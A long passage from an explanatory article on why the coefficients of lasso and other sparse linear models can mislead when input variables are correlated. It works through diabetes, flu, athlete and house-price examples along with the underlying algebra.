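# Why the non-zero coefficients of a sparse linear model can mislead when its input variables are correlated

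## What a sparse linear model is and why it is called interpretable

A linear model predicts an outcome by multiplying each input variable by a number, its coefficient, and adding up the results. In a sparse linear model most coefficients are exactly zero, which leaves a short formula that a person can read and check. This is why such models are called interpretable. Hospitals use formulas of this kind to estimate the risk of stroke or death, and criminologists have used them since the 1920s to predict who will break parole. But when input variables are correlated, meaning that they tend to rise and fall together, the variables that stay in the formula, and the size and sign of their coefficients, depend on which other variables are in it. A reader who can see the whole formula can therefore still be wrong to assume that the variables in it are the ones that matter in the world.

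A set of medical records that statisticians have reanalysed for two decades shows the parts. Efron, Hastie and colleagues (2004), in *Least Angle Regression*, worked with 442 diabetes patients. For each patient they had ten measurements: age, sex, body mass index, average blood pressure and six values from a blood sample, among them total cholesterol, LDL and HDL cholesterol, and glucose. The outcome was a score for how far the disease had progressed one year later. The first patient in their table is 59, with a body mass index of 32.1 and a score of 151. The second is 48, with an index of 21.6 and a score of 75. A linear model of these data has the form

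predicted progression = β₀ + β₁ × age + β₂ × sex + β₃ × body mass index + … + β₁₀ × glucose

where β₀ is a constant and the other βs are the coefficients. Ordinary least squares, the standard way of fitting, finds the values that make the sum of squared prediction errors as small as possible. It almost never produces a coefficient of exactly zero.

Raw coefficients are hard to compare because the variables are measured in different units, such as years for age and kilograms per square metre for body mass index. Analysts therefore usually standardise the variables first by subtracting each variable's average and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of spread. A coefficient then gives the change in the prediction when that variable rises by one standard deviation and the others stay fixed.

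Correlation, written ρ, is a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two variables move together along a straight line. LDL is one component of total cholesterol, so a strong correlation between the two is expected. Sorting the first six patients by total cholesterol also puts their LDL values almost in order.

### How the lasso produces exact zeros

Tibshirani (1996), in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, set out to combine the strengths of two older methods. Subset selection keeps some variables and drops the rest. It gives readable models, but a small change in the data can produce a very different one. Ridge regression shrinks all the coefficients smoothly, which makes it steadier, but it sets none of them to zero. The lasso minimises

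(1/2N) Σᵢ (yᵢ − Σⱼ βⱼxᵢⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ |βⱼ|

Here N is the number of patients, yᵢ is the outcome for patient i with the average subtracted, and xᵢⱼ is that patient's value on standardised variable j. The first term measures prediction error. The second is the penalty, which is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients multiplied by the penalty strength λ. Tibshirani used an equivalent form that caps this sum at a value t, where a larger λ corresponds to a lower cap.

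The lasso's zeros are easiest to see when the input variables are uncorrelated. If the outcome is standardised too, each least-squares coefficient equals that variable's correlation with the outcome. If three variables have coefficients of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.08, the lasso with λ = 0.10 takes 0.10 off the size of each, stopping at zero, and gives 0.40, 0.20 and 0. Ridge regression penalises the squares of the coefficients and multiplies all three by the same factor, so no setting of the penalty brings any of them to zero. A factor of 0.8, for example, gives 0.40, 0.24 and 0.064.

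The difference comes from how the two methods penalize small coefficients. Under the lasso, moving a coefficient from 0 to 0.01 adds a penalty of 0.01 × λ, and a weak variable does not improve the fit enough to offset it. Ridge regression squares the coefficient, so the same move adds only 0.0001 × λ, and every variable that is even slightly useful gets some weight. Tibshirani also showed the difference geometrically. With two variables, the coefficients that the lasso's cap allows form a diamond whose corners lie on the axes, where one coefficient is zero, and the best allowed fit is often at a corner. The ridge region is a circle, which has no corners.

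When the variables are correlated, a variable's coefficient stays at zero as long as the variable's covariance (correlation before rescaling) with the residual, the part of the outcome that the fitted model fails to predict, is no larger than λ in absolute size. An excluded variable therefore adds too little to what is already in the formula, but it may still be strongly related to the outcome. On the diabetes data, Efron and colleagues started with every coefficient at zero and slowly raised the cap. Body mass index entered the model first, then a triglyceride measure, blood pressure and HDL.

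A lasso coefficient can also have the opposite sign to the least-squares coefficient for the same variable. Tibshirani showed that this can happen when there are more than two variables and they are at least moderately correlated.

### Three senses of transparency

People who call such a model interpretable may mean different things. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes three meanings: simulatability, algorithmic transparency and decomposability.

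A model is simulatable if a person can work through the whole calculation from the inputs and coefficients in reasonable time. Sparse models do best on this kind of interpretability. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives a screening score for sleep apnoea as an example. A patient gets 4 points for being 60 or older, 4 for hypertension, 2 for a body mass index of at least 30 and another 2 for at least 40, and loses 6 for being female. Any total above 1 counts as positive. A woman of 65 with hypertension and a body mass index of 32 scores 4 + 4 + 2 − 6 = 4, so the doctor refers her for a diagnostic test. The doctor can do this sum by hand, and the patient can check it.

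Scores like this are sparse linear models with whole-number coefficients, and they are common. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, traces them back to a parole model of 1928 and counts hundreds that physicians have developed. An algorithm that optimises accuracy and sparsity together produced one recent score, 2HELPS2B, which intensive care units use to treat critically ill patients. There are good practical arguments for sparsity, since people can hold only seven things in mind at once, plus or minus two, and typing five entries into a form by hand leaves less room for error than typing 130.

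Experiments support the claim about simulation, but what people gain from it is less clear. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear model. Participants saw a model with either two or eight variables, with its coefficients shown or hidden, but the predictions were the same for everyone. Those who saw the two-variable model with its coefficients were best at working out what it would predict, but they did not follow its good predictions more closely. Participants who saw coefficients were also worse at correcting the model on odd apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms. That gap nearly disappeared when the researchers added a note pointing out the odd layout, so information overload is the likely cause.

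Algorithmic transparency concerns the fitting procedure. Lipton notes that for linear models, one can prove that training converges to a unique solution. Except in degenerate cases, such as when input variables are exact duplicates, two analysts who fit the lasso to the same data with the same λ will get the same coefficients.

Correlation between input variables undermines decomposability, the sense of interpretability in which each part of a model, including each coefficient, has an intuitive meaning of its own. A coefficient seems to represent the strength of the association between its variable and the outcome, but Lipton warns that this meaning is fragile. In his example, the association between flu vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy or immunodeficiency.

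Some invented numbers show how that can happen. Suppose frail people catch flu more often and also get vaccinated more often:

| | Vaccinated | Unvaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Frail | 800 people, 20% catch flu | 200 people, 25% catch flu |
| Robust | 200 people, 2% catch flu | 800 people, 7% catch flu |
| Everyone | 1,000 people, 16.4% catch flu | 1,000 people, 10.6% catch flu |

A linear model with vaccination as its only variable gives it a coefficient of +5.8 percentage points. Adding frailty to the model changes that coefficient to −5. The first figure is the marginal association, which compares vaccinated with unvaccinated people without holding anything else fixed. The second is the conditional association, which compares people who differ in vaccination but are alike in frailty. A coefficient always measures an association conditional on the other variables in the model and on nothing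 else. The marginal and conditional figures agree when the variables are uncorrelated, but they can differ, even in sign, when the variables are correlated.

Both numbers are calculated correctly. An insurer who knows only the vaccination record should expect more flu among the vaccinated and is right to use +5.8 to predict it, but that figure is wrong for someone deciding whether to have the injection.

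KDnuggets' *The Myth of Model Interpretability*, the 2015 article from which the paper grew, gives an example closer to what the lasso does. In a model that diagnoses diabetes, one would expect a positive coefficient on sugar intake and a negative one on exercise. But if the data also include blood glucose, a much better predictor, the weight shifts to glucose, because sugar intake may be useful only when glucose is missing. Under a lasso penalty, the coefficient on sugar intake could easily be zero. A reader might conclude that diet has nothing to do with diabetes, when diet may be part of why glucose is high.

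### Two readings of a non-zero coefficient

A non-zero coefficient means that the model uses the variable. If the variable increases by one unit and the others stay fixed, the prediction changes by exactly the coefficient, even when the variables are correlated. Readers may also take the coefficient to mean that the variable matters in the world, for example that it is an important factor in a disease or that changing it would change the outcome, but the formula does not establish this.

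The best-known defence of sparse models rests on the first reading. Rudin objects to explaining a complicated or secret model with a second, simpler one, as ProPublica did with the COMPAS risk score used in American courts, and prefers models whose explanations are faithful to what they compute. Rudin uses "explanation" to mean how a model works, and expressly distinguishes this from how the world works. Rudin and colleagues also argue, convincingly if the claim is only about the model, that a sparse linear model needs no separate tool to estimate what each variable contributed, since anyone can see which variables it uses and how.

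The second reading is easy to slip into, though, and it appeared early. Tibshirani wanted the lasso partly for interpretation, to find the smaller subset of variables with the "strongest effects". Efron and colleagues wrote that if the model with body mass index, triglycerides, blood pressure and HDL predicted adequately, the statisticians could report those four variables "as the important ones". A 2008 review, *Least angle and ℓ1 penalized regression*, describes the aim for the same data as finding a small subset of variables that fits well, which would suggest that those variables are important factors in disease progression.

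HDL is on that list, but a model with more variables can leave it out. *A unified approach to model selection and sparse recovery* (2009) reports a lasso fit to the same 442 patients with a lighter penalty, set by cross-validation, which means trying out penalties on patients held back from the fitting. All ten variables except HDL had non-zero coefficients, presumably because the other blood measurements had come to carry HDL's information. Total cholesterol had a coefficient of −568.6, and LDL, which is a large part of total cholesterol, had +301.6. On the second reading, cholesterol slows the disease but a large part of it speeds the disease up. On the first reading, the two coefficients don't conflict, because the variables are correlated and their coefficients make sense only together. Three other sparse methods in the same comparison selected the same six variables, again without HDL,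 while *New explanations and inference for least angle regression* (2026) estimates that only the first five steps of the path reflect real correlation. The number of variables identified as important in these data can therefore be four, five, six or nine, depending on the analysis.

Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, allow the second reading only if the selected set of variables is stable. An analyst can then treat those variables as meaningfully related to the outcome and interpret the size and direction of their coefficients. They say nobody should interpret the coefficients if small changes in the data produce a different set. They also distinguish this reading from causal inference. A stable association may suggest a cause, which researchers then have to test by other means.

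Stability seems necessary, but it can't be enough. If we collected a million flu records instead of two thousand but left out frailty, the coefficient on vaccination would be close to +5.8 in every resample, and it would still mislead anyone deciding about the vaccine.

Physicists have reached a similar view. In *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression*, Sharma, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that a coefficient should meet two conditions before anyone interprets it. It should barely change from one data set to the next, and it should make physical sense, so that similar variables get coefficients of the same sign and comparable size. One of their tests used 21,263 superconducting materials and 81 variables, many of them different averages of the same atomic property. They studied least squares and ridge regression, which keep all the variables, and found that when inputs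 are correlated, nearly identical variables can get large coefficients of opposite sign even if the model predicts new data well. Good predictions are therefore not evidence that individual coefficients are meaningful. An earlier study of glass-forming liquids, *Interpretability of linear regression models of glassy dynamics* (2025), adds that a model should use a limited number of variables, which sparsity helps achieve, and that each variable should have a clear physical meaning.

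Outside knowledge can also support the second reading. CHADS₂, a score for stroke risk in patients with an irregular heartbeat, gives points for five risk factors. According to Ustun, Tracà and Rudin (2014), in *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Interpretable Classification*, its designers assigned the points by hand, and the five factors were already well known. The evidence that they matter comes from earlier medical research, not from the score. The same paper acknowledges that correlated variables often give linear models coefficients whose signs experts find implausible, and it proposes forcing the signs to agree with what the experts believe. Doctors may well be willing to use the resulting score, but signs that the analyst has imposed are not evidence that the experts are right.

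Some critics would drop the label "interpretable" altogether. Salih and Wang (2024), in *Are Linear Regression Models White Box and Interpretable?*, argue that linear models deserve the same suspicion as complex ones. One weak part of their case is the claim that a linear model cannot explain an individual prediction, such as why a bank turned down a particular mortgage application. It can in the first sense, because each variable contributes exactly its coefficient times its value in every case, as Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) point out in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*. The complaint that standardising hides the units has some force for a lay reader, but dividing a coefficient by the variable's standard deviation restores them.

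Salih and Wang's point about correlation is much stronger. Textbooks define a coefficient as the effect of one more unit of a variable "holding the others constant", but Salih and Wang object that in medicine the other variables do not stay constant. Although Mucsányi and colleagues count sparse linear models as intrinsically interpretable, they accept much the same limit, that a coefficient measures a variable's importance to the model only if the variables are uncorrelated and on the same scale. One could select uncorrelated variables beforehand, but Salih and Wang observe that medical researchers usually want to keep all the variables because each has its own clinical meaning. In the diabetes data, the coefficient of −568.6 applies to a patient whose total cholesterol rises by a full standard deviation while LDL stays constant, and such patients hardly ever occur.

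## How correlation changes the coefficients: a worked example

The cholesterol coefficients in the diabetes data come from a model with nine other variables in play, which makes the cause of their odd signs hard to see. Two variables are enough to show it. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are standardised, that their correlation is ρ, and that the outcome is

y = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + noise

where b₁ and b₂ are the true effects and the noise is unrelated to both variables. To begin with, suppose also that there are so many observations that sampling error disappears.

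### Leaving one variable out

An analyst who has only x₁ fits y on x₁ alone. Among cases where x₁ is one unit higher, x₂ is on average ρ units higher, so the outcome is higher by b₁ on account of x₁ and by a further ρb₂ on account of x₂. The coefficient on x₁ comes out as

b₁ + ρb₂

Suppose the true effects are 0.5 for x₁ and 0.4 for x₂, and the correlation between them is 0.9. An analyst who has only x₁ gets a coefficient of 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.86, where the second term is the omitted-variable bias. An analyst who has only x₂ gets 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.85. Each analyst credits a single variable with nearly all of the combined effect.

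Leaving out x₂ makes the predictions only slightly worse, so their quality gives little sign that it is missing. With a noise variance of 0.23, the outcome has a variance of 1. The two variables together explain 77% of that variance, and x₁ alone explains 0.86², or 74%.

The bias can also reverse a coefficient's sign. If b₂ were −0.8, the coefficient on x₁ would be 0.5 − 0.72 = −0.22, even though x₁ raises the outcome. The same happens in the flu example, where vaccination lowered the risk by 5 points, frailty raised it by 18, and the vaccinated were 60 percentage points more likely to be frail. Leaving out frailty therefore gives vaccination a coefficient of −5 + 0.6 × 18 = +5.8 points.

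### When the lasso drops a variable

Given both variables, the lasso drops one only under certain conditions. These conditions follow from two rules about a variable's covariance with the residual. This covariance is at most λ in absolute value if the variable is excluded, and exactly λ if its coefficient is positive.

Suppose x₁ is in the formula with a positive coefficient and x₂ is out. Then β₁ = b₁ + ρb₂ − λ, which is the omitted-variable coefficient minus λ. The covariance of x₂ with the outcome is b₂ + ρb₁, and x₁ already accounts for ρβ₁ of that. What remains is

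b₂ + ρb₁ − ρβ₁ = (1 − ρ²)b₂ + ρλ

Since x₂ is out, this has to lie between −λ and λ. Subtracting ρλ throughout and dividing by 1 − ρ², which equals (1 − ρ)(1 + ρ), gives

−λ/(1 − ρ) ≤ b₂ ≤ λ/(1 + ρ)

So when x₁ has a positive coefficient, the lasso excludes x₂ exactly when b₂ lies in this interval. The result also holds in a finite sample, provided that ρ is the correlation in the sample and b₂ is the coefficient that ordinary least squares gives x₂ when both variables are in the model. With λ = 0.1 the interval looks like this:

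| Correlation ρ | The lasso excludes x₂ if b₂ is between |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.10 and 0.10 |
| 0.5 | −0.20 and 0.067 |
| 0.9 | −1.00 and 0.053 |
| 0.99 | −10.00 and 0.050 |

Without correlation the interval is symmetric, and the lasso drops x₂ only if its effect is small. As the correlation rises, the positive limit hardly moves while the negative one runs away. The expression (1 − ρ²)b₂ + ρλ explains why. At ρ = 0.9 the effect of x₂ counts for only 0.19 of its size, because x₁ already carries the rest of the variation in x₂. The penalty has also held the coefficient on x₁ down by 0.1, which leaves something in the residual for x₂ to pick up, worth 0.09. A positive effect needs to add only 0.01 to reach the threshold of 0.1, whereas a negative effect has to use up the 0.09 and then go another 0.1 below zero. (For negative correlations the interval leans the other way.)

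Strong correlation alone does not make the lasso drop a variable. When both coefficients are positive, the lasso shrinks each by λ/(1 + ρ). In the example with effects of 0.5 and 0.4, setting λ = 0.1 shrinks each coefficient by 0.053, to 0.45 and 0.35, so both variables stay in the model. The lasso drops x₂ only once λ reaches 0.76, when the coefficient on x₁ is down to 0.10.

In 1996, Robert Tibshirani generated 100 points from y = 6x₁ + 3x₂ without noise, at five correlations between x₁ and x₂ from 0 to 0.90, and fitted the lasso and ridge regression under increasingly tight limits on the coefficients. The lasso estimates followed the same path at every correlation. Both coefficients fell by equal amounts, from 6 and 3 to 5 and 2, then 4 and 1, and the coefficient of x₂ reached zero when that of x₁ reached 3. The ridge estimates took a different path at each correlation.

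### Effects that cancel

The long negative side of the interval is where the lasso can hide something large. Imagine a group of athletes, with x₁ the calories each one eats, x₂ the calories each one burns, and y the weight gained. Those who burn more eat more, so let ρ = 0.9, with effects of 1 and −0.8. The covariance of x₁ with weight gain is only 1 − 0.72 = 0.28, and that of x₂ is −0.8 + 0.9 = 0.10, which even has the wrong sign. (At b₂ = −0.9 it would be zero, and x₂ would look unrelated to the outcome, as suppressor variables do.)

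With λ = 0.1, the exclusion interval runs from −1 to 0.053. Since −0.8 lies inside it, x₂ gets a coefficient of zero, and x₁ gets 0.28 − 0.10 = 0.18. A reader of this model would conclude that eating has a modest effect on weight and exercise has none, although both effects are large. The coefficient on x₁ is 0.82 too low. Omitted-variable bias accounts for 0.72 of that error, and the direct effect of the penalty accounts for only 0.10.

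x₂ returns to the model once λ falls below 0.08, but the coefficients recover slowly as λ decreases further. When two positively correlated variables have coefficients of opposite sign, the lasso shrinks each coefficient toward zero by λ/(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.9, this is 19 times the shrinkage when the signs agree. So λ = 0.05 gives coefficients of 0.5 and −0.3, and even λ = 0.01 gives 0.9 and −0.7.

Someone who chose λ by cross-validation would probably notice the problem in this case, because the model with x₁ alone captures only about a third of the variance that the two variables explain together. Cross-validation is a weaker safeguard when the noise is large or the model has hundreds of variables. In the latter case, the same λ applies to every variable, and the gain from one cancelling pair may not be enough to lower it.

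Dropping variables with small effects can also bias the estimate of another variable's effect. Economists often want to estimate the effect of one treatment, such as a savings plan, while adjusting for hundreds of control variables. If they use the lasso to choose the controls, they risk omitting one that affects both the treatment and the outcome. A popular method called post double lasso therefore runs the lasso twice, once to predict the outcome from the controls and once to predict the treatment. It then fits an ordinary regression of the outcome on the treatment and every control that either run selected. *Omitted variable bias of Lasso-based inference methods* (Wüthrich and Zhu, 2019) showed that both runs can miss the same relevant control, and that the resulting bias can be large compared with the standard error. In the paper's simulations, this happened even with 10,000 observations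 and 4,000 controls, only five of which mattered. The paper also found substantial bias in subsamples of two real data sets, one on American 401(k) retirement plans and one on the racial gap in test scores, when there were many more observations than controls.

The controls most at risk are those that barely vary, such as an indicator for a category with few people in it. Rescaling them doesn't help, because a larger spread comes with a smaller coefficient and the product stays the same. Lowering the penalty doesn't help in general either. Wüthrich and Zhu suggest raising the penalty above the recommended level to see whether the estimated effect moves, and adding by hand the controls that belong in the model according to economic theory. They note that their results do not contradict the theory behind the method, which guarantees negligible bias only in the limit. When there are fewer controls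 than observations, an ordinary regression on all of them avoids the bias but gives somewhat wider confidence intervals.

### Sampling noise and the coin-toss story

Zou and Hastie (2005) wrote in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net* that if a group of variables has very high pairwise correlations, the lasso "tends to select only one" and "does not care which one is selected". The idea goes back at least to this paper, but many accounts overstate it, saying that the lasso always picks one of two correlated variables at random. Zou and Hastie had gene data in mind, with thousands of variables and often fewer than 100 samples. They proposed the elastic net, which adds a ridge penalty, to keep such groups together. *A Stable Lasso* (Nouraie, Zhu and Muller, 2025) still refers to "random selection among correlated variables" as the problem to solve.

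The fitting procedure itself contains no randomness, so any randomness has to come from the sample, and the exclusion interval shows how much there is. Take the effects of 0.5 and 0.4 again, now with a correlation of 0.99, 100 observations, a residual variance of 0.23 and λ = 0.1. Sharma and colleagues give the textbook formula for the variance of a least-squares coefficient:

variance = (residual variance / N) × 1/(1 − R²)

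Here R² is the share of the variable's variation that the other input variables explain, which equals ρ² when there are two variables. The first factor is 0.0023 and the second is about 50, so the standard error of each coefficient is about 0.34. The lasso drops x₂ when its least-squares coefficient falls below 0.050. This threshold is 1.03 standard errors below the true value of 0.4, so the lasso drops x₂ in about 15% of samples. For x₁ the threshold is 1.32 standard errors below the true value, and the lasso drops it in about 9% of samples. It keeps both variables in the remaining three quarters.

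Even at a correlation of 0.99, the lasso usually selects both variables, and when it drops one, it more often drops the weaker. At a correlation of 0.9, the standard error is 0.11 and the lasso drops x₂ in fewer than one sample in a thousand. Keeping the correlation at 0.99 but using ten times as many observations has about the same effect. A heavier penalty makes the lasso drop variables more often. With λ = 0.5 and 100 observations, it drops x₂ in about 33% of samples and x₁ in about 23%.

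The claim that the lasso chooses arbitrarily among correlated variables is more accurate for larger groups. Suppose ten variables, each correlated at 0.99 with the others, share a total effect of 0.9 equally, so that each has an effect of 0.09 with a standard error of about 0.45. The lasso will usually keep only a few of them, and which ones it keeps depends almost entirely on the sample.

The sum of the two coefficients varies much less across samples than either coefficient does. In the two-variable example, the lasso coefficients add up to about 0.80 in nearly every sample, with a standard error of 0.05. When the lasso drops x₂, the coefficient of x₁ rises to about 0.80, and vice versa. One hundred observations are plenty to estimate the pair's joint effect but too few to determine how it divides between the two variables, and coefficients of 0.80 and 0 don't show this uncertainty.

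The lasso can also mistakenly keep a variable that has no effect. If only x₁ mattered, with an effect of 0.9, x₂ would still get a non-zero coefficient in about 44% of samples of this size.

If x₁ and x₂ are identical, even a fixed data set does not determine their lasso coefficients, because only the sum of the coefficients affects the predictions. Suppose the best sum is 0.8. Then 0.8 and 0, 0.4 and 0.4, and 0 and 0.8 all give the same predictions and the same penalty of 0.8λ. Zou and Hastie proved that every split of 0.8 into two non-negative coefficients is a solution. A pair such as 1.0 and −0.2 predicts equally well but has a penalty of 1.2λ, so it is not a lasso solution. Ridge regression has a single solution, 0.4 and 0.4 before its own shrinkage, because equal coefficients have the smallest sum of squares.

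Which split the software returns depends on the algorithm. This can happen even when no two variables are identical, if some are exact combinations of others in the right proportions. *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (Ryan Tibshirani, 2012) gives an example with five observations and ten variables. One algorithm selected four variables, with coefficients of −0.893, 0.620, 0.375 and 0.497, while another selected only the first three, with coefficients of −0.893, 0.869 and 0.624. The predictions are identical, and the absolute values of the coefficients add up to the same total apart from rounding, as they must, but whether the fourth variable seems to matter depends on which algorithm the analyst used.

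Tibshirani showed that the lasso solution is unique with probability one if the input variables come from a continuous distribution, as exact physical measurements do, even when there are more variables than observations. Multiple solutions can arise only with discrete data, such as counts and categories, or with variables computed from others. He also showed that two lasso solutions for the same data and λ never give a variable opposite signs. In least squares, by contrast, at least one variable always has opposite signs in different solutions when variables outnumber observations. Tibshirani also describes how to compute the lowest and highest coefficient each variable can have across all lasso solutions, which shows which variables every solution includes.

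### An irrelevant variable that enters first

More data eventually settle the contest between x₁ and x₂ in the examples with noise. With three variables, there are cases that more data do not settle. Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, built one from two uncorrelated variables with effects of 2 and 3 and a third variable that has no effect at all:

x₃ = ⅔x₁ + ⅔x₂ + ⅓ × noise

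The factors give x₃ a variance of 1, like the others. Its covariance with the outcome is ⅔ × 2 + ⅔ × 3 = 3.33, which is higher than that of x₁ (2) or x₂ (3). As the penalty comes down from a high value, x₃ is therefore the first variable to enter the model, and in their simulation with 1,000 observations it never left again. Without sampling error, the coefficients work out as follows:

| λ | x₁ (true effect 2) | x₂ (true effect 3) | x₃ (true effect 0) |
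|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

At λ = 1, x₃ has the largest coefficient even though it has no effect, and one of the two real causes has a coefficient of zero. This happens because adding ⅔x₁ + ⅔x₂ to the prediction increases the penalty by 1⅓ × λ, while adding x₃ changes the prediction by nearly the same amount and increases the penalty by only λ.

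No choice of λ avoids this. Suppose the lasso had selected exactly x₁ and x₂. The penalty would hold each coefficient λ below its true value, leaving λx₁ + λx₂ in the residual. The covariance of x₃ with the residual would then be ⅔λ + ⅔λ = 1⅓λ. The lasso excludes a variable only if this covariance is at most λ, so it must select x₃ too. This is true for any positive λ and any number of observations. With a larger sample, λ can be smaller, so the predictions become accurate and the coefficient on x₃ shrinks towards zero, but x₃ is still selected.

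The general rule is the irrepresentable condition. To check it, one regresses each irrelevant variable on the relevant ones, multiplies each coefficient by +1 or −1 to match the sign of that relevant variable's true effect, and adds the results. The condition holds if the total is below 1 in absolute value for every irrelevant variable. Zhao and Yu proved that, with a fixed number of variables, this is almost exactly the condition under which the lasso finds the right variables and signs as the data grow, where the "almost" concerns totals that approach 1. In *High-Dimensional Graphs and Variable Selection with the Lasso*, Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2006) independently found a similar condition while using the lasso to identify which variables in a network are directly connected. They also found that the penalty that is best for prediction does not recover the right connections.

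The signs of the effects matter as much as the strength of the correlations. If the effects are −2 and 3 instead of 2 and 3, the total for x₃ is −⅔ + ⅔ = 0, and with a suitable penalty the lasso correctly leaves x₃ out, even though the correlations among the three variables are unchanged. With only two variables, one of them irrelevant, the total is ρ, so the condition holds for any correlation short of perfect. The documentation of scikit-learn, a widely used programming library, therefore overstates the problem in its warning that the lasso cannot select the right variables if they are correlated.

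The condition is certain to hold if no correlation exceeds a limit just under 1/(2q − 1), where q is the number of relevant variables. That allows correlations up to about 0.33 with two relevant variables but only 0.11 with five, and Zhao and Yu concede that the limit is too low to be realistic for larger models. They also drew random correlation matrices and counted how many met the condition. With 32 variables, the condition held in 83% of matrices when four variables were relevant and in 1.3% when 16 were. With 256 variables, it held in 19.5% when 32 were relevant and in none when 64 were. Real correlations aren't random draws like these, so the percentages are only a rough guide to how often the condition holds in practice, but the lasso's list does seem most trustworthy when very few variables are relevant. An analyst cannot check the condition directly, because that requires knowing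 which variables are relevant.

### What happens without a penalty

The mistake with x₃ does not occur in ordinary least squares. With 1,000 observations and a noise variance of 1, the least-squares coefficient on x₃ is zero, give or take 0.095, and the error shrinks as the sample grows. Least squares would also recover the effects of 1 and −0.8 in the athletes example, with a standard error of 0.11 for 100 athletes and a residual variance of 0.23. Its problems with correlated variables are unstable coefficients and coefficients with opposite signs.

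Sharma and colleagues separate these two problems. The first is that correlation inflates a coefficient's variance by the factor 1/(1 − R²), called the variance inflation factor. By a common rule of thumb, a factor above 10 is severe. In the superconductor data, one version of the average atomic radius has a factor of about 10,000, which makes its standard error 100 times what it would be without correlation. Yet its coefficient is one of the largest in the model. When they fitted the model to 500 resamples of 810 materials each, many coefficients varied by as much as their average size. With 20 times as many materials per resample, the variation shrank as expected.

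The opposite signs stayed. In the larger samples the model explained 73.5% of the variance in new data, about as much as in the data used to fit it, so overfitting was not to blame. But the mean and the geometric mean of atomic mass, which are nearly the same quantity and have correlations of the same sign with the critical temperature, still had coefficients of opposite sign. A formula for two variables shows how this comes about. If r₁ and r₂ are their correlations with a standardised outcome, the least-squares coefficients are

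½ × [(r₁ + r₂)/(1 + ρ) ± (r₁ − r₂)/(1 − ρ)]

with the plus sign for x₁ and the minus sign for x₂. Take r₁ = 0.60 and r₂ = 0.55. At ρ = 0.9 the coefficients are 0.55 and 0.05. At ρ = 0.99 the last term divides the small difference of 0.05 by 0.01, and the coefficients become 2.79 and −2.21.

scikit-learn's *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models* fits a regression with a negligible penalty to data on 534 workers from a 1985 American survey. The model predicts the base-10 logarithm of the wage from education, experience, age and several other variables. Its coefficient is +0.035 for experience and −0.031 for age, which seems to imply that growing older lowers pay. The two signs sometimes swap when the model is refitted to different parts of the data. In these records, age is almost exactly years of education plus years of experience plus six, so workers with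 the same education and experience are almost always the same age. Substituting that sum for age gives nearly identical predictions, but the coefficient on experience falls to about 0.004 and the one on education falls from 0.055 to 0.024. The apparent wage gain from a year of schooling therefore drops from 13% to under 6%.

Sharma and colleagues conclude that physicists should select fewer variables, for example with the lasso. With λ = 0.1, the lasso changes the coefficients 2.79 and −2.21 to 0.50 and 0, because −2.21 is well inside the exclusion interval for a correlation of 0.99. It gives this same result whether the large coefficients are an artefact, for instance of a curved relationship or an unrecorded third variable, or x₂ really does lower the outcome, as exercise does in the athletes example. In the first case the change may be an improvement, but in the second the lasso has removed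 a real effect.

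## House prices and breast cancer genes: equal accuracy from different variables

The worked examples used two or three variables with true effects chosen in advance. Nobody knows the true effects in real data, but an analyst can fit the same model to several samples and compare the selected variables. Economists have done this with house prices, and cancer researchers with breast tumour genes. In both cases, the selected variables changed a great deal from sample to sample, but prediction accuracy changed much less.

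### Ten samples of American homes

Mullainathan and Spiess (2017), in *Machine Learning*, predicted the logarithm of home value from 150 variables describing a home's size, layout, quality and location, using data on 51,808 owner-occupied homes from the 2011 American Housing Survey. After fitting to 10,000 of the homes, the lasso predicted the values of the other 41,808 at least as well as ordinary least squares with all 150 variables. The lasso explained 43.3% of the variance, and ordinary least squares explained 41.7%.

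The lasso's formula did not include the number of dining rooms. To test whether this meant that dining rooms were unimportant for house prices, given everything else in the survey, Mullainathan and Spiess divided all the homes at random into ten groups of about 5,180 and fitted the lasso to each group separately. They used the same penalty strength for every group, the value at which a lasso fitted to a random tenth of the homes had best predicted the rest. Because the penalty was fixed, the ten formulas could differ only because the groups contained different homes.

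In every group the lasso gave more than half of the variables a coefficient of zero, but they were not the same variables each time, and the ten lists had few stable patterns in common. The share of variance explained stayed roughly constant. Mullainathan and Spiess attribute this to correlation. The number of rooms and the floor area of a house, for example, can substitute for each other in a formula, so formulas with quite different variables give similar predictions. The absence of dining rooms from a formula is therefore little evidence about whether buyers pay for them. The same caution applies to reading the coefficient on race in a wage model as a measure of discrimination.

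A lasso fit also doesn't include standard errors, which in an ordinary regression would be large when variables are interchangeable. Without them, its zero coefficients look like evidence that the omitted variables don't matter.

It is less clear how much of the instability comes from correlation. The published chart shows only whether each coefficient is zero, so a variable whose coefficient is tiny in one group and zero in the next counts as a change. If the penalty is light, a variable unrelated to prices and to all the other variables will also enter some of the formulas by chance. The experiment does not separate these cases from those in which one correlated variable replaces another. Some of the correlation is also deliberate. Mullainathan and Spiess typically add coarse versions of detailed variables, such as the census region alongside the state, because a penalised model can then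 predict better with fewer coefficients. This makes the list of selected variables harder to interpret.

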